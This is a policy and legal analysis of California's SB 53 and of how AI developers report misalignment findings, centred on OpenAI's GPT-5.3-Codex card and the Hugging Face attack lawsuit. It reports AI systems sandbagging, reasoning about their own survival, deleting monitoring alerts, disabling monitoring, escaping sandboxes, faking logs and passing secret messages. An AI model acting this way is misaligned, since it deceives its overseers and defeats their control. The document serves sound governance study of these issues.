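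OpenAI had already answered in the system card. A note at the end of the section on internal deployment said the company had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It could be read as requiring safeguards against misalignment for every internal deployment of a High cyber model. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods.

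An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The spokesperson said the company was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

The choice between these interpretations mattered because OpenAI conceded much of the rest. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for about five months, but asynchronously, so it could not stop harm as it happened. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring was not adequate to support a report showing that its internal safeguards were sufficient. If the Midas Project had interpreted the framework correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

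Under OpenAI's interpretation, the case depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

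Some of the card's contents support that argument. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence does not prove that the model had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, because OpenAI had not set a threshold for it.

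But OpenAI applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. Applying the cybersecurity standard to autonomy would have been more cautious and would probably have triggered the disputed safeguards.

People also disagreed about whether the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The best independent support for OpenAI comes from the commentary on the 2025 text. The commentator thought only that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered safeguards against misalignment.

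Even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release, as Calvin and the Midas Project pointed out. SB 53 would have allowed this, though OpenAI would have had to publish any material change with a justification. Instead, OpenAI announced its interpretation in the system card for the model whose release depended on it. To its credit, OpenAI did so publicly, which gave critics much of their evidence.

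No public ruling followed. In February, California Attorney General Bonta, the only official who can enforce the act's penalties, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law, but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The lawsuit he filed in November also centres on the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

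Developers still don't know how the state will interpret an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, which gives that party a reason to be clear. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer may do better with an ambiguous promise than a clear one. It can choose the convenient meaning once it knows what its model can do.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises

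In the February card, OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

In the meantime, OpenAI had adopted a different document to satisfy the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published this document on 28 May and designated it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as remaining the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

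This arrangement makes it harder to argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework automatically breaches SB 53. OpenAI can now say that its legal promises are the ones in the newer document, many of which give it discretion.

| Topic under SB 53 | OpenAI's wording or commitment in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none yet for harmful manipulation |
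| Mitigations | "Appropriate" measures; no deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Internal use | Covered "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight |
| Updates | An assessment at least every 12 months; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |

In the May document, OpenAI firmly promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, although OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. The wording is about as strong as that of the equivalent promise in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, so the document doesn't show that SB 53 made OpenAI's promises vaguer across the board. The looser language is mostly in newer subjects, including loss of control, where OpenAI calls its tiers "exploratory" except for risks related to AI self-improvement.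 OpenAI may have chosen this language out of caution about legal liability or because the science is immature, and the text would be much the same either way.

The loss-of-control tiers also measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks, though not as well as an expert, and deceives people only in narrow scenarios that prompt it to. A Tier 2 model works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A model that often disobeys but always gets caught has no obvious place in these tiers. A developer could therefore assign the right tier and still tell readers little about how often the model misbehaves.

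In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to apply even these tiers. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its three main releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards had no sections for the new framework's four categories. The watchdog counted this as three breaches of SB 53. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to the results it had published under the Preparedness Framework.

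This reply works better for some risks than for others. The new framework's description of a Tier 2 cyber model closely matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of a High cyber model, so readers can convert one rating to the other. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers have nothing to compare for that risk, except perhaps the results on AI self-improvement.

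OpenAI could also rely on the wording of its framework, which commits it to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But if it did assess loss of control under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. Otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable in the months when its agents were escaping from test environments. Neither the state nor a court has publicly decided the question.

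Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The old policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

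According to Semafor's headline, the company wanted to avoid a slowdown. The condition about competitors suggests a more specific concern, that less careful companies might overtake Anthropic if it stopped without a clear lead. Critics can answer that a pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and that a developer can nearly always point to a competitor close behind. Anthropic built the new policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, giving up some of its commitment to stop and putting more emphasis on explaining what it was doing.

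SB 53 doesn't prevent a change like this. A developer can drop a pledge even from its legally required framework if it publishes the new text and a justification on time. For anyone worried about spin, an open rewrite is better than a disputed interpretation, because readers can compare the two versions and see exactly what the company gave up.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine leading AI companies twice a year. In its last index before the Hugging Face attack, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute said they did so while publicly suggesting that they were open to pausing. Competition alone could explain these changes, but SB 53 gives companies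 another reason to drop a precise promise before they have to keep it.

### Whether published reports have changed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best baseline. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about how they build their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

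The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the first index's average of 37 in 2023. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta's score also fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5, and Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. IBM scored 95, so a high score was possible.

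Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but this is poor evidence that the Code made them more open. Most of the difference came from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies, rather than from risk evaluations. Signing was also voluntary, so companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign. Mistral AI signed, but its score fell by 37 points and it finished among the bottom three.

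Wan and colleagues are cautious about outside pressure as an explanation. They think the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency. They also found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort.

The scoring ended before October 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect, so the results can serve only as a starting point, but they suggest where the law is likely to have the least effect. Companies already tended to publish evaluations of risks but gave limited information about their methods and too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 doesn't fill those gaps because it asks only for summaries.

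OpenAI's system cards are consistent with this. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex came out five weeks after the act took effect, and its reporting on misalignment largely continued earlier practice. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI noted that Apollo's conclusions about scheming were similar to those in earlier reports.

The card is more precise about some findings than others. Apollo tested sabotage by telling the model to compromise another model, and the model scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI also reported that 0.55% of the model's reasoning was in non-Latin script, up from 0.016% for GPT-5. It gave no rate for covert deception, saying only that the rate was low, comparable to that of earlier models, and not zero.

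The card was similarly vague about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI reported that the model "sometimes" did this but gave no rate, so readers can't tell whether the next model is better or worse. OpenAI also reported that in some cases the model had reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. The introduction mentions neither finding.

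This only loosely fits the prediction that developers will make bad results harder to interpret. OpenAI reported the sabotage score precisely, even though it is also unflattering. It also printed the phrase about survival, which a company intent on hiding the finding would have cut.

Another passage shows how much a finding's placement in a report affects how it reads. In a simulated hacking exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that it was blocked from finishing. It then found a key in a log that the designers had left exposed, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI reported the episode as evidence of hacking skill and called it "realistic but unintended tradecraft".

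That is a fair description, since OpenAI had set the model the task of evading defences. But the episode also shows that the model would tamper with monitoring in a way its testers had not planned. OpenAI mentions neither the episode nor Apollo's findings in the card's section on misalignment and internal deployment, where it says it had no evidence of a tendency to escape or to sabotage internal research. That statement is compatible with Apollo's findings, because doing badly on a biology quiz is different from sabotaging internal research. Still, someone who read only that section would get a more reassuring picture than someone who read the whole card.

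In February, OpenAI's monitoring covered internal use of Codex through standard tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, along with "safety cases" and a review before a model moves to the next stage of development. OpenAI attributes these changes to the Hugging Face attack and does not present them as a response to SB 53.

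Events in the months in between also cast some doubt on OpenAI's use of monitoring as evidence. In the February card, OpenAI took its monitoring results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. According to the Associated Press's report on California's lawsuit, the suit says OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A spokesperson said that since July the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned activity. The October disclosure shows why a clean monitoring record is limited evidence, though it doesn't show that the February statement about GPT-5.3-Codex was wrong.

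Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of SB 53. Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, models became far more capable, the EU's duties took effect and the Hugging Face attack made misalignment front-page news. The February card discussed internal deployment at length because the model was OpenAI's first to be rated High for cybersecurity, a rating it could have received without any new law. SB 53 also applied to every large frontier developer from the same day, so it is hard to find a similar company that the law didn't cover.

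A reader also cannot tell why a finding is missing from a later card. The model may not have shown the behaviour, the developer may not have tested for it, or the developer may have tested for it and left out the result. To separate these explanations, an outside evaluator would have to run the same tests on successive models and publish the results for readers to compare with what the developer reported.

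## The ban on false or misleading statements

Developers choose most of what goes into their safety reports, but SB 53 restricts what they can say about safety. It bans certain false or misleading statements in any medium, including blog posts and interviews as well as the documents the act requires. As written, the ban is the act's most direct limit on spin, but it covers few subjects. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it cited older, more general laws on the complaint's title page.

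### What the ban covers

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the first part of the ban applies to every frontier developer. It prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or about how the developer manages that risk. The second part applies only to large frontier developers and covers statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their own frameworks. Both parts exempt a statement "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

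A smaller developer that breaks the first part of the ban faces no fine under the act itself.

Whether a false statement breaks the ban depends partly on its subject. A company could falsely claim that its coding agent never deletes customers' files without breaking the ban, because lost files are not a catastrophic risk. Statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk are probably a wider category than statements about the risk itself. A developer that falsely says it monitors its experimental agents around the clock could break the ban if that monitoring is part of its plan for keeping control of them, even if no agent ever causes a catastrophe.

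The act doesn't define "materially". In securities cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had heard from doctors that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court held that they could still be material. A similar approach would suit misalignment findings, which often rest on a few runs. But a court would first have to decide whose view of importance counts under SB 53, since a safety researcher might care a great deal about 12 runs that a customer would ignore.

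A developer can use the exemption only if it was both honest and reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe, but hasn't looked at the test results, may be acting in good faith but not reasonably. A developer that makes a defensible claim it privately disbelieves fails the honesty requirement. The exemption also seems to depend on what the developer knew when it made the statement. OpenAI's claim in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment would therefore not lose its protection merely because the company later learned that some agents could disable monitoring.

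California's legislators added the exemption while narrowing the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's committee analysis.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has nearly the same ban and the same exemption, with a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead banned large developers from knowingly making false statements, or materially misleading statements or omissions, in or about the documents the act required. Violations would have been harder to prove, because the state would have had to show knowledge, and the ban would not have covered a misleading interview on some other subject. But it explicitly covered omissions, which neither state's current ban mentions.

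### Five ways to describe one finding

In the earlier example, a model switched off its logging tool in 12 of 1,000 coding tasks. Suppose the developer's framework treats this as an early sign that the company could lose control of a model, so any statement about the finding counts as a statement about catastrophic risk. The developer could describe the finding in several ways.

| Kind of statement | What the developer writes | Does the ban plausibly cover it? |
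|---|---|---|
| False | "In our tests, the model never switched off its logging tool." | Yes, if 12 runs are material |
| Misleading by omission | "Our logs from 1,000 coding tasks contain no harmful actions." | Probably |
| Vague | "The model was occasionally overeager in completing its tasks." | Probably not |
| Opinion | "We believe the risk of losing control of this model is very low." | Only if the developer doesn't believe it or has no reasonable basis for it |
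| Silence | Nothing about the test | No |

The sentence about the logs could be true, because a log can't record what a model did after it turned logging off. But a reader would assume the logs covered every task from start to finish. Not mentioning the gaps makes the statement misleading, and a developer that knew about them would struggle to claim good faith.

The vague sentence is harder to challenge because it makes no claim precise enough to be plainly false. A prosecutor could argue that nobody would describe disabling a monitor as "overeager", but the developer could reply that the model was trying to finish its task faster and the monitor was in its way. Vague wording already suits a company that wants to minimise a finding without lying, and the ban gives the company another reason to use it.

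Statements of opinion can also be misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. By the same reasoning, a developer that wrote "we believe the risk is very low" when its own safety team had objected would be in a weaker position than one whose team agreed.

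### Whether the ban rewards silence

Critics worry that the ban discourages companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. Someone might call a candid statement misleading if it turned out to be wrong, a risk that a company can avoid by saying nothing. The pressure to keep quiet would be greatest when a company's view differed from the prevailing one, because the company would find it harder to convince others that it had been reasonable.

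Securities law has addressed the difference between silence and half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. The UN's shipping agency had adopted a limit on sulphur that threatened demand for the fuel, but Macquarie didn't discuss it in its public filings. Its shares later fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that the silence was fraud because a separate securities regulation required companies to disclose known trends.

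The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The anti-fraud rule that Moab relied on bans untrue statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. It doesn't ban a pure omission, even when another rule required the company to disclose the information. The Court explained that a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

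Courts don't have to follow *Macquarie* when they interpret SB 53, but the ban applies to a "statement", so the same distinction probably holds. The developer that boasts about clean logs has made a misleading statement, unlike the one that publishes nothing about its logging test.

The best reply to the critics is that the act's reporting duties sometimes prevent developers from staying silent. If the logging test was part of a risk assessment under the framework, leaving it out of the transparency report could breach the duty to publish a compliant report, whether or not it breached the ban. Similarly, after *Macquarie*, the Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish a company that ignores the disclosure regulation. Under SB 53, the Attorney General enforces both the ban and the reporting duties, with the same maximum penalty for each.

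This reply doesn't apply to misalignment findings that developers have no duty to disclose. A developer can still decline to publish an awkward research result or to answer an interviewer's question about loss of control, and most of what the public knows about misalignment comes from voluntary disclosures such as research papers and interviews.

Some evidence suggests that the ban hasn't silenced anyone. OpenAI published unflattering results about GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after it took effect, and in September the company promised to lean towards disclosure. The Hugging Face attack had made silence damaging by then, so the September promise is weak evidence of what companies would do in a quieter year. The exemption should also reassure a company that is trying to be honest. If a lawyer put the chance of a maximum fine for a candid sentence at one in a hundred, the expected fine would be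 $10,000, too little to justify a company of this size staying silent. The company would probably worry more about legal bills and bad publicity.

### How large the penalties are

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation is 0.005% of $20 billion, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have been 0.05%, and the European ceiling of 3% would be $600 million. OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since then, which would make SB 53's maximum a smaller share of revenue and raise the European ceiling.

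California would have to prove 600 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to match the European figure. The act ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to award the maximum each time. If a developer put one misleading sentence in 50 documents and a court counted each document as a separate violation, the maximum total penalty would be $50 million in California, or 0.25% of revenue. In New York it would be $148 million if the court treated the first as a first violation and the other 49 as later ones.

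The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. "Incomplete" is broader than anything in the Californian ban and would cover some omissions. But the provision covers only what developers tell the Commission, so a fine for a misleading public blog post would need another legal basis.

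*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. This gap may matter more than the size of the fine, since a larger penalty deters little if nobody can tell that a statement was misleading. The act does give the state one source of information, since employees can report materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's framework, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

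### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026, which followed the July attack on Hugging Face, is the most important test so far of what a developer can say about its own safety. Attorney General Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants not yet named. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it is the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

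IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. California also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

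The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public several assurances that were misleading:

- it conducted its experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, were secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing real damage
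- it put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development

Against these statements, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

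Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. Companies often call their safeguards "robust" or "appropriate", and courts often dismiss such words as sales talk. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim, and monitoring records could show whether it was true.

OpenAI allegedly admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the claim changed meaning as people repeated it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's press statement, which called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Mint then described the attack as one of at least 80 reported cyber incidents. IBTimes UK more carefully noted that these were cases the company itself had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone doesn't show how serious most of the incidents were.

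OpenAI denies misconduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out and said that OpenAI had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes this, and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Both sides could be right about the facts, because OpenAI's claim is about severity and the company hasn't said publicly how it would rank the two incidents.

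The state and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has told investigators. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri told Myrow that OpenAI had not stonewalled and had briefed the Attorney General's office several times. He told the Associated Press that the company had taken steps since July that included publishing detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

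The complaint's title page doesn't show whether the suit accuses OpenAI of breaching SB 53. The page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance section of the Civil Code, and neither of the two claims is brought directly under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and the state can use a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice. The unfair-competition claim could therefore include a breach of SB 53.

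The complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But the allegation doesn't name the policies, and an internal rule about sandboxes may not be part of the framework. The title page is therefore not evidence that the Attorney General examined SB 53 and found no breach.

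### If consumer law is the stronger constraint

The Unfair Competition Law gives a prosecutor several advantages in challenging a misleading safety claim. It covers claims about any risk, including risks far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and good faith is no defence. A court can also order the company to change its practices, whereas the only remedy SB 53 specifies for a misleading statement is a civil penalty.

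Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million. The total would depend on how many violations a court counted. Eighty against each of the two named companies would come to only $400,000, but courts can count far more. In a Californian case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted more than 275,000 misleading communications under the consumer law Bonta is using and a related one on false advertising. At $1,250 each, they came to about $344 million, which an appeal court cut to $302 million in 2022. Matching the European ceiling of $600 million would take 240,000 violations at the full $2,500. The potential fine against OpenAI is very hard to estimate, because a court might not treat an assurance in a blog post like a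 brochure handed to a patient.

The law can apply to what a company says about its own conduct, as well as to its advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued over Nike's press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to help sell its goods. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. OpenAI's statements about how it tests its models look fairly similar, though the company could argue that it was contributing to a public debate about AI.

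Other states are using the same kind of law. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's unfair trade practices law, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and downplayed dangerous errors. The case concerns harm to users rather than escaping agents, but the argument about safety assurances is similar.

If this is the law developers fear most, it should lead them to promise less when they describe misalignment findings, because the risk comes from a gap between what a company promises and what later emerges. Their lawyers would replace "constant oversight" with "we use a range of monitoring tools", which is more cautious but tells readers less. That would reduce spin through flat reassurances but encourage vague wording.

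The developer can also narrow the gap by disclosing less about what goes wrong. NPR reports that California's allegations draw partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other companies may conclude that anything they volunteer could be used against them in court. But a company that had admitted the weaknesses of its monitoring early would have made fewer misleading assurances, and California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

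Consumer law does little about omissions. Californian courts generally treat an omission as fraudulent only if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. SB 53 could strengthen that law by creating duties to disclose. The framework and transparency reports also create a record of a company's claims, which a prosecutor can later compare with internal documents. These required disclosures may turn out to be more useful than the act's ban on false or misleading statements.

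Timing is another weakness of consumer law. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and only after other people had discovered it. If a model never causes a visible incident, prosecutors may never pursue a misleading assurance about it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence in the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may not see that account if the two sides settle.

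### The free-speech challenge

A law about what companies say about their products can be challenged under the First Amendment. The ban would probably survive a challenge where it applies to marketing, because the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. An executive's essay about whether AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to call commercial, and the Court gives even lies more protection outside commerce. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours.

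The duties to publish are more vulnerable because they compel speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. A model's release date clearly qualifies, but a company's assessment of the chance that its model escapes control may not, since experts disagree about the evidence and the concept.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has allowed some compelled disclosures and blocked others. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), it let a city require mobile phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radio-frequency exposure. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it upheld an injunction against a California requirement that online companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful material, because the requirement forced companies to give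 opinions on a contested subject. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with the social media company X against a law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In November 2025, it blocked a California law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change while it considered an appeal.

A challenger to SB 53 could say that a report on catastrophic risk resembles the reports in *NetChoice*, because the developer has to judge how dangerous its product might be. California could reply that the act only requires developers to summarise assessments they chose to carry out, using thresholds they wrote themselves. That reply isn't conclusive, since the law in *X Corp.* also required companies to report on their own policies. The state's better argument is probably that a model's ability to help with a cyberattack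 is a product hazard, closer to radiation from a phone than to a political view about speech.

xAI is already testing these arguments against a related law. It has asked a federal court to block AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, partly on free-speech grounds. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* reports that the state opposed the request. A description of training data is more factual than a risk assessment, so a ruling against AB 2013 on free-speech grounds would be a bad sign for SB 53. A ruling upholding AB 2013 would be weaker evidence that SB 53 would survive a similar challenge.

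These cases also limit a state's control over how developers word a finding. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down part of a rule that made companies declare when they had not found their products to be "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court objected to making a company condemn its own goods in the government's words. A law that required developers to label certain test results "misalignment" would face the same objection, but SB 53 lets developers choose their own words.

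## Which incidents must be reported

SB 53's reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet the act's definition of a critical safety incident. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state office that receives these reports concluded that the attack did not meet that definition.

### The four categories

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

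1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation meant to bring out that behaviour

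The first three categories require actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of them this way to address opposition to the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. As a result, a developer would have no duty under the first category to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone was hurt.

Only the fourth category covers a warning sign that comes before any harm, so it matters most for misalignment findings. But it requires deception as well as disobedience. If a coding agent working inside the company switches off its logging tool and makes no attempt to hide this, the event arguably isn't reportable, because the agent has escaped monitoring without deceiving anyone. If the agent also writes fake log entries, the event might be reportable, provided it meets the other conditions.

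News reports conflict on how this category treats testing. *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants*, an AFP report published in Mint when Newsom signed the act, said that companies would have to report dangerous deceptive behaviour during testing. In July 2026, KQED wrote that the act expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI had been running. The act's text falls between these accounts. It excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a model that deceives its developer during some other test could still trigger a report.

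A developer in California normally has 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. In New York, the corresponding deadlines are 72 and 24 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, and all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

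A report in California or New York must contain four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

A developer could fit the required information into one paragraph. It doesn't have to explain what caused the incident, how long the incident went unnoticed, or what the developer has changed since. In California, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

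### The Hugging Face attack and the fourth category

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so the first three categories don't apply.

Arnold and Llerena (July 2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the attack against each part of the fourth category. They found it uncertain whether the attack met each one and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

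The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But they could also have been using every available means to finish their task, and public accounts at the time didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence makes it easier to argue that the incident involved deception. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report on the attack. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The act refers to "deceptive techniques", which suggests that what the model did matters more than what it intended. Faking a log seems a clear example, though OpenAI could still say that software has no intention to deceive.

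The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to produce one. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test encourages a model to get around controls, especially with the filters off. But the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill doesn't need to elicit.

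The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of conduct. But Arnold and Llerena thought the attack was too far removed from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. They also pointed out that most improvements in AI capabilities raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions.

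The best counterargument is that this part of the definition concerns risk, and the other three categories already deal with harm. Agents that break into one company's servers without being told to might do the same to a hospital or a power company. The act also includes damage to intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion.

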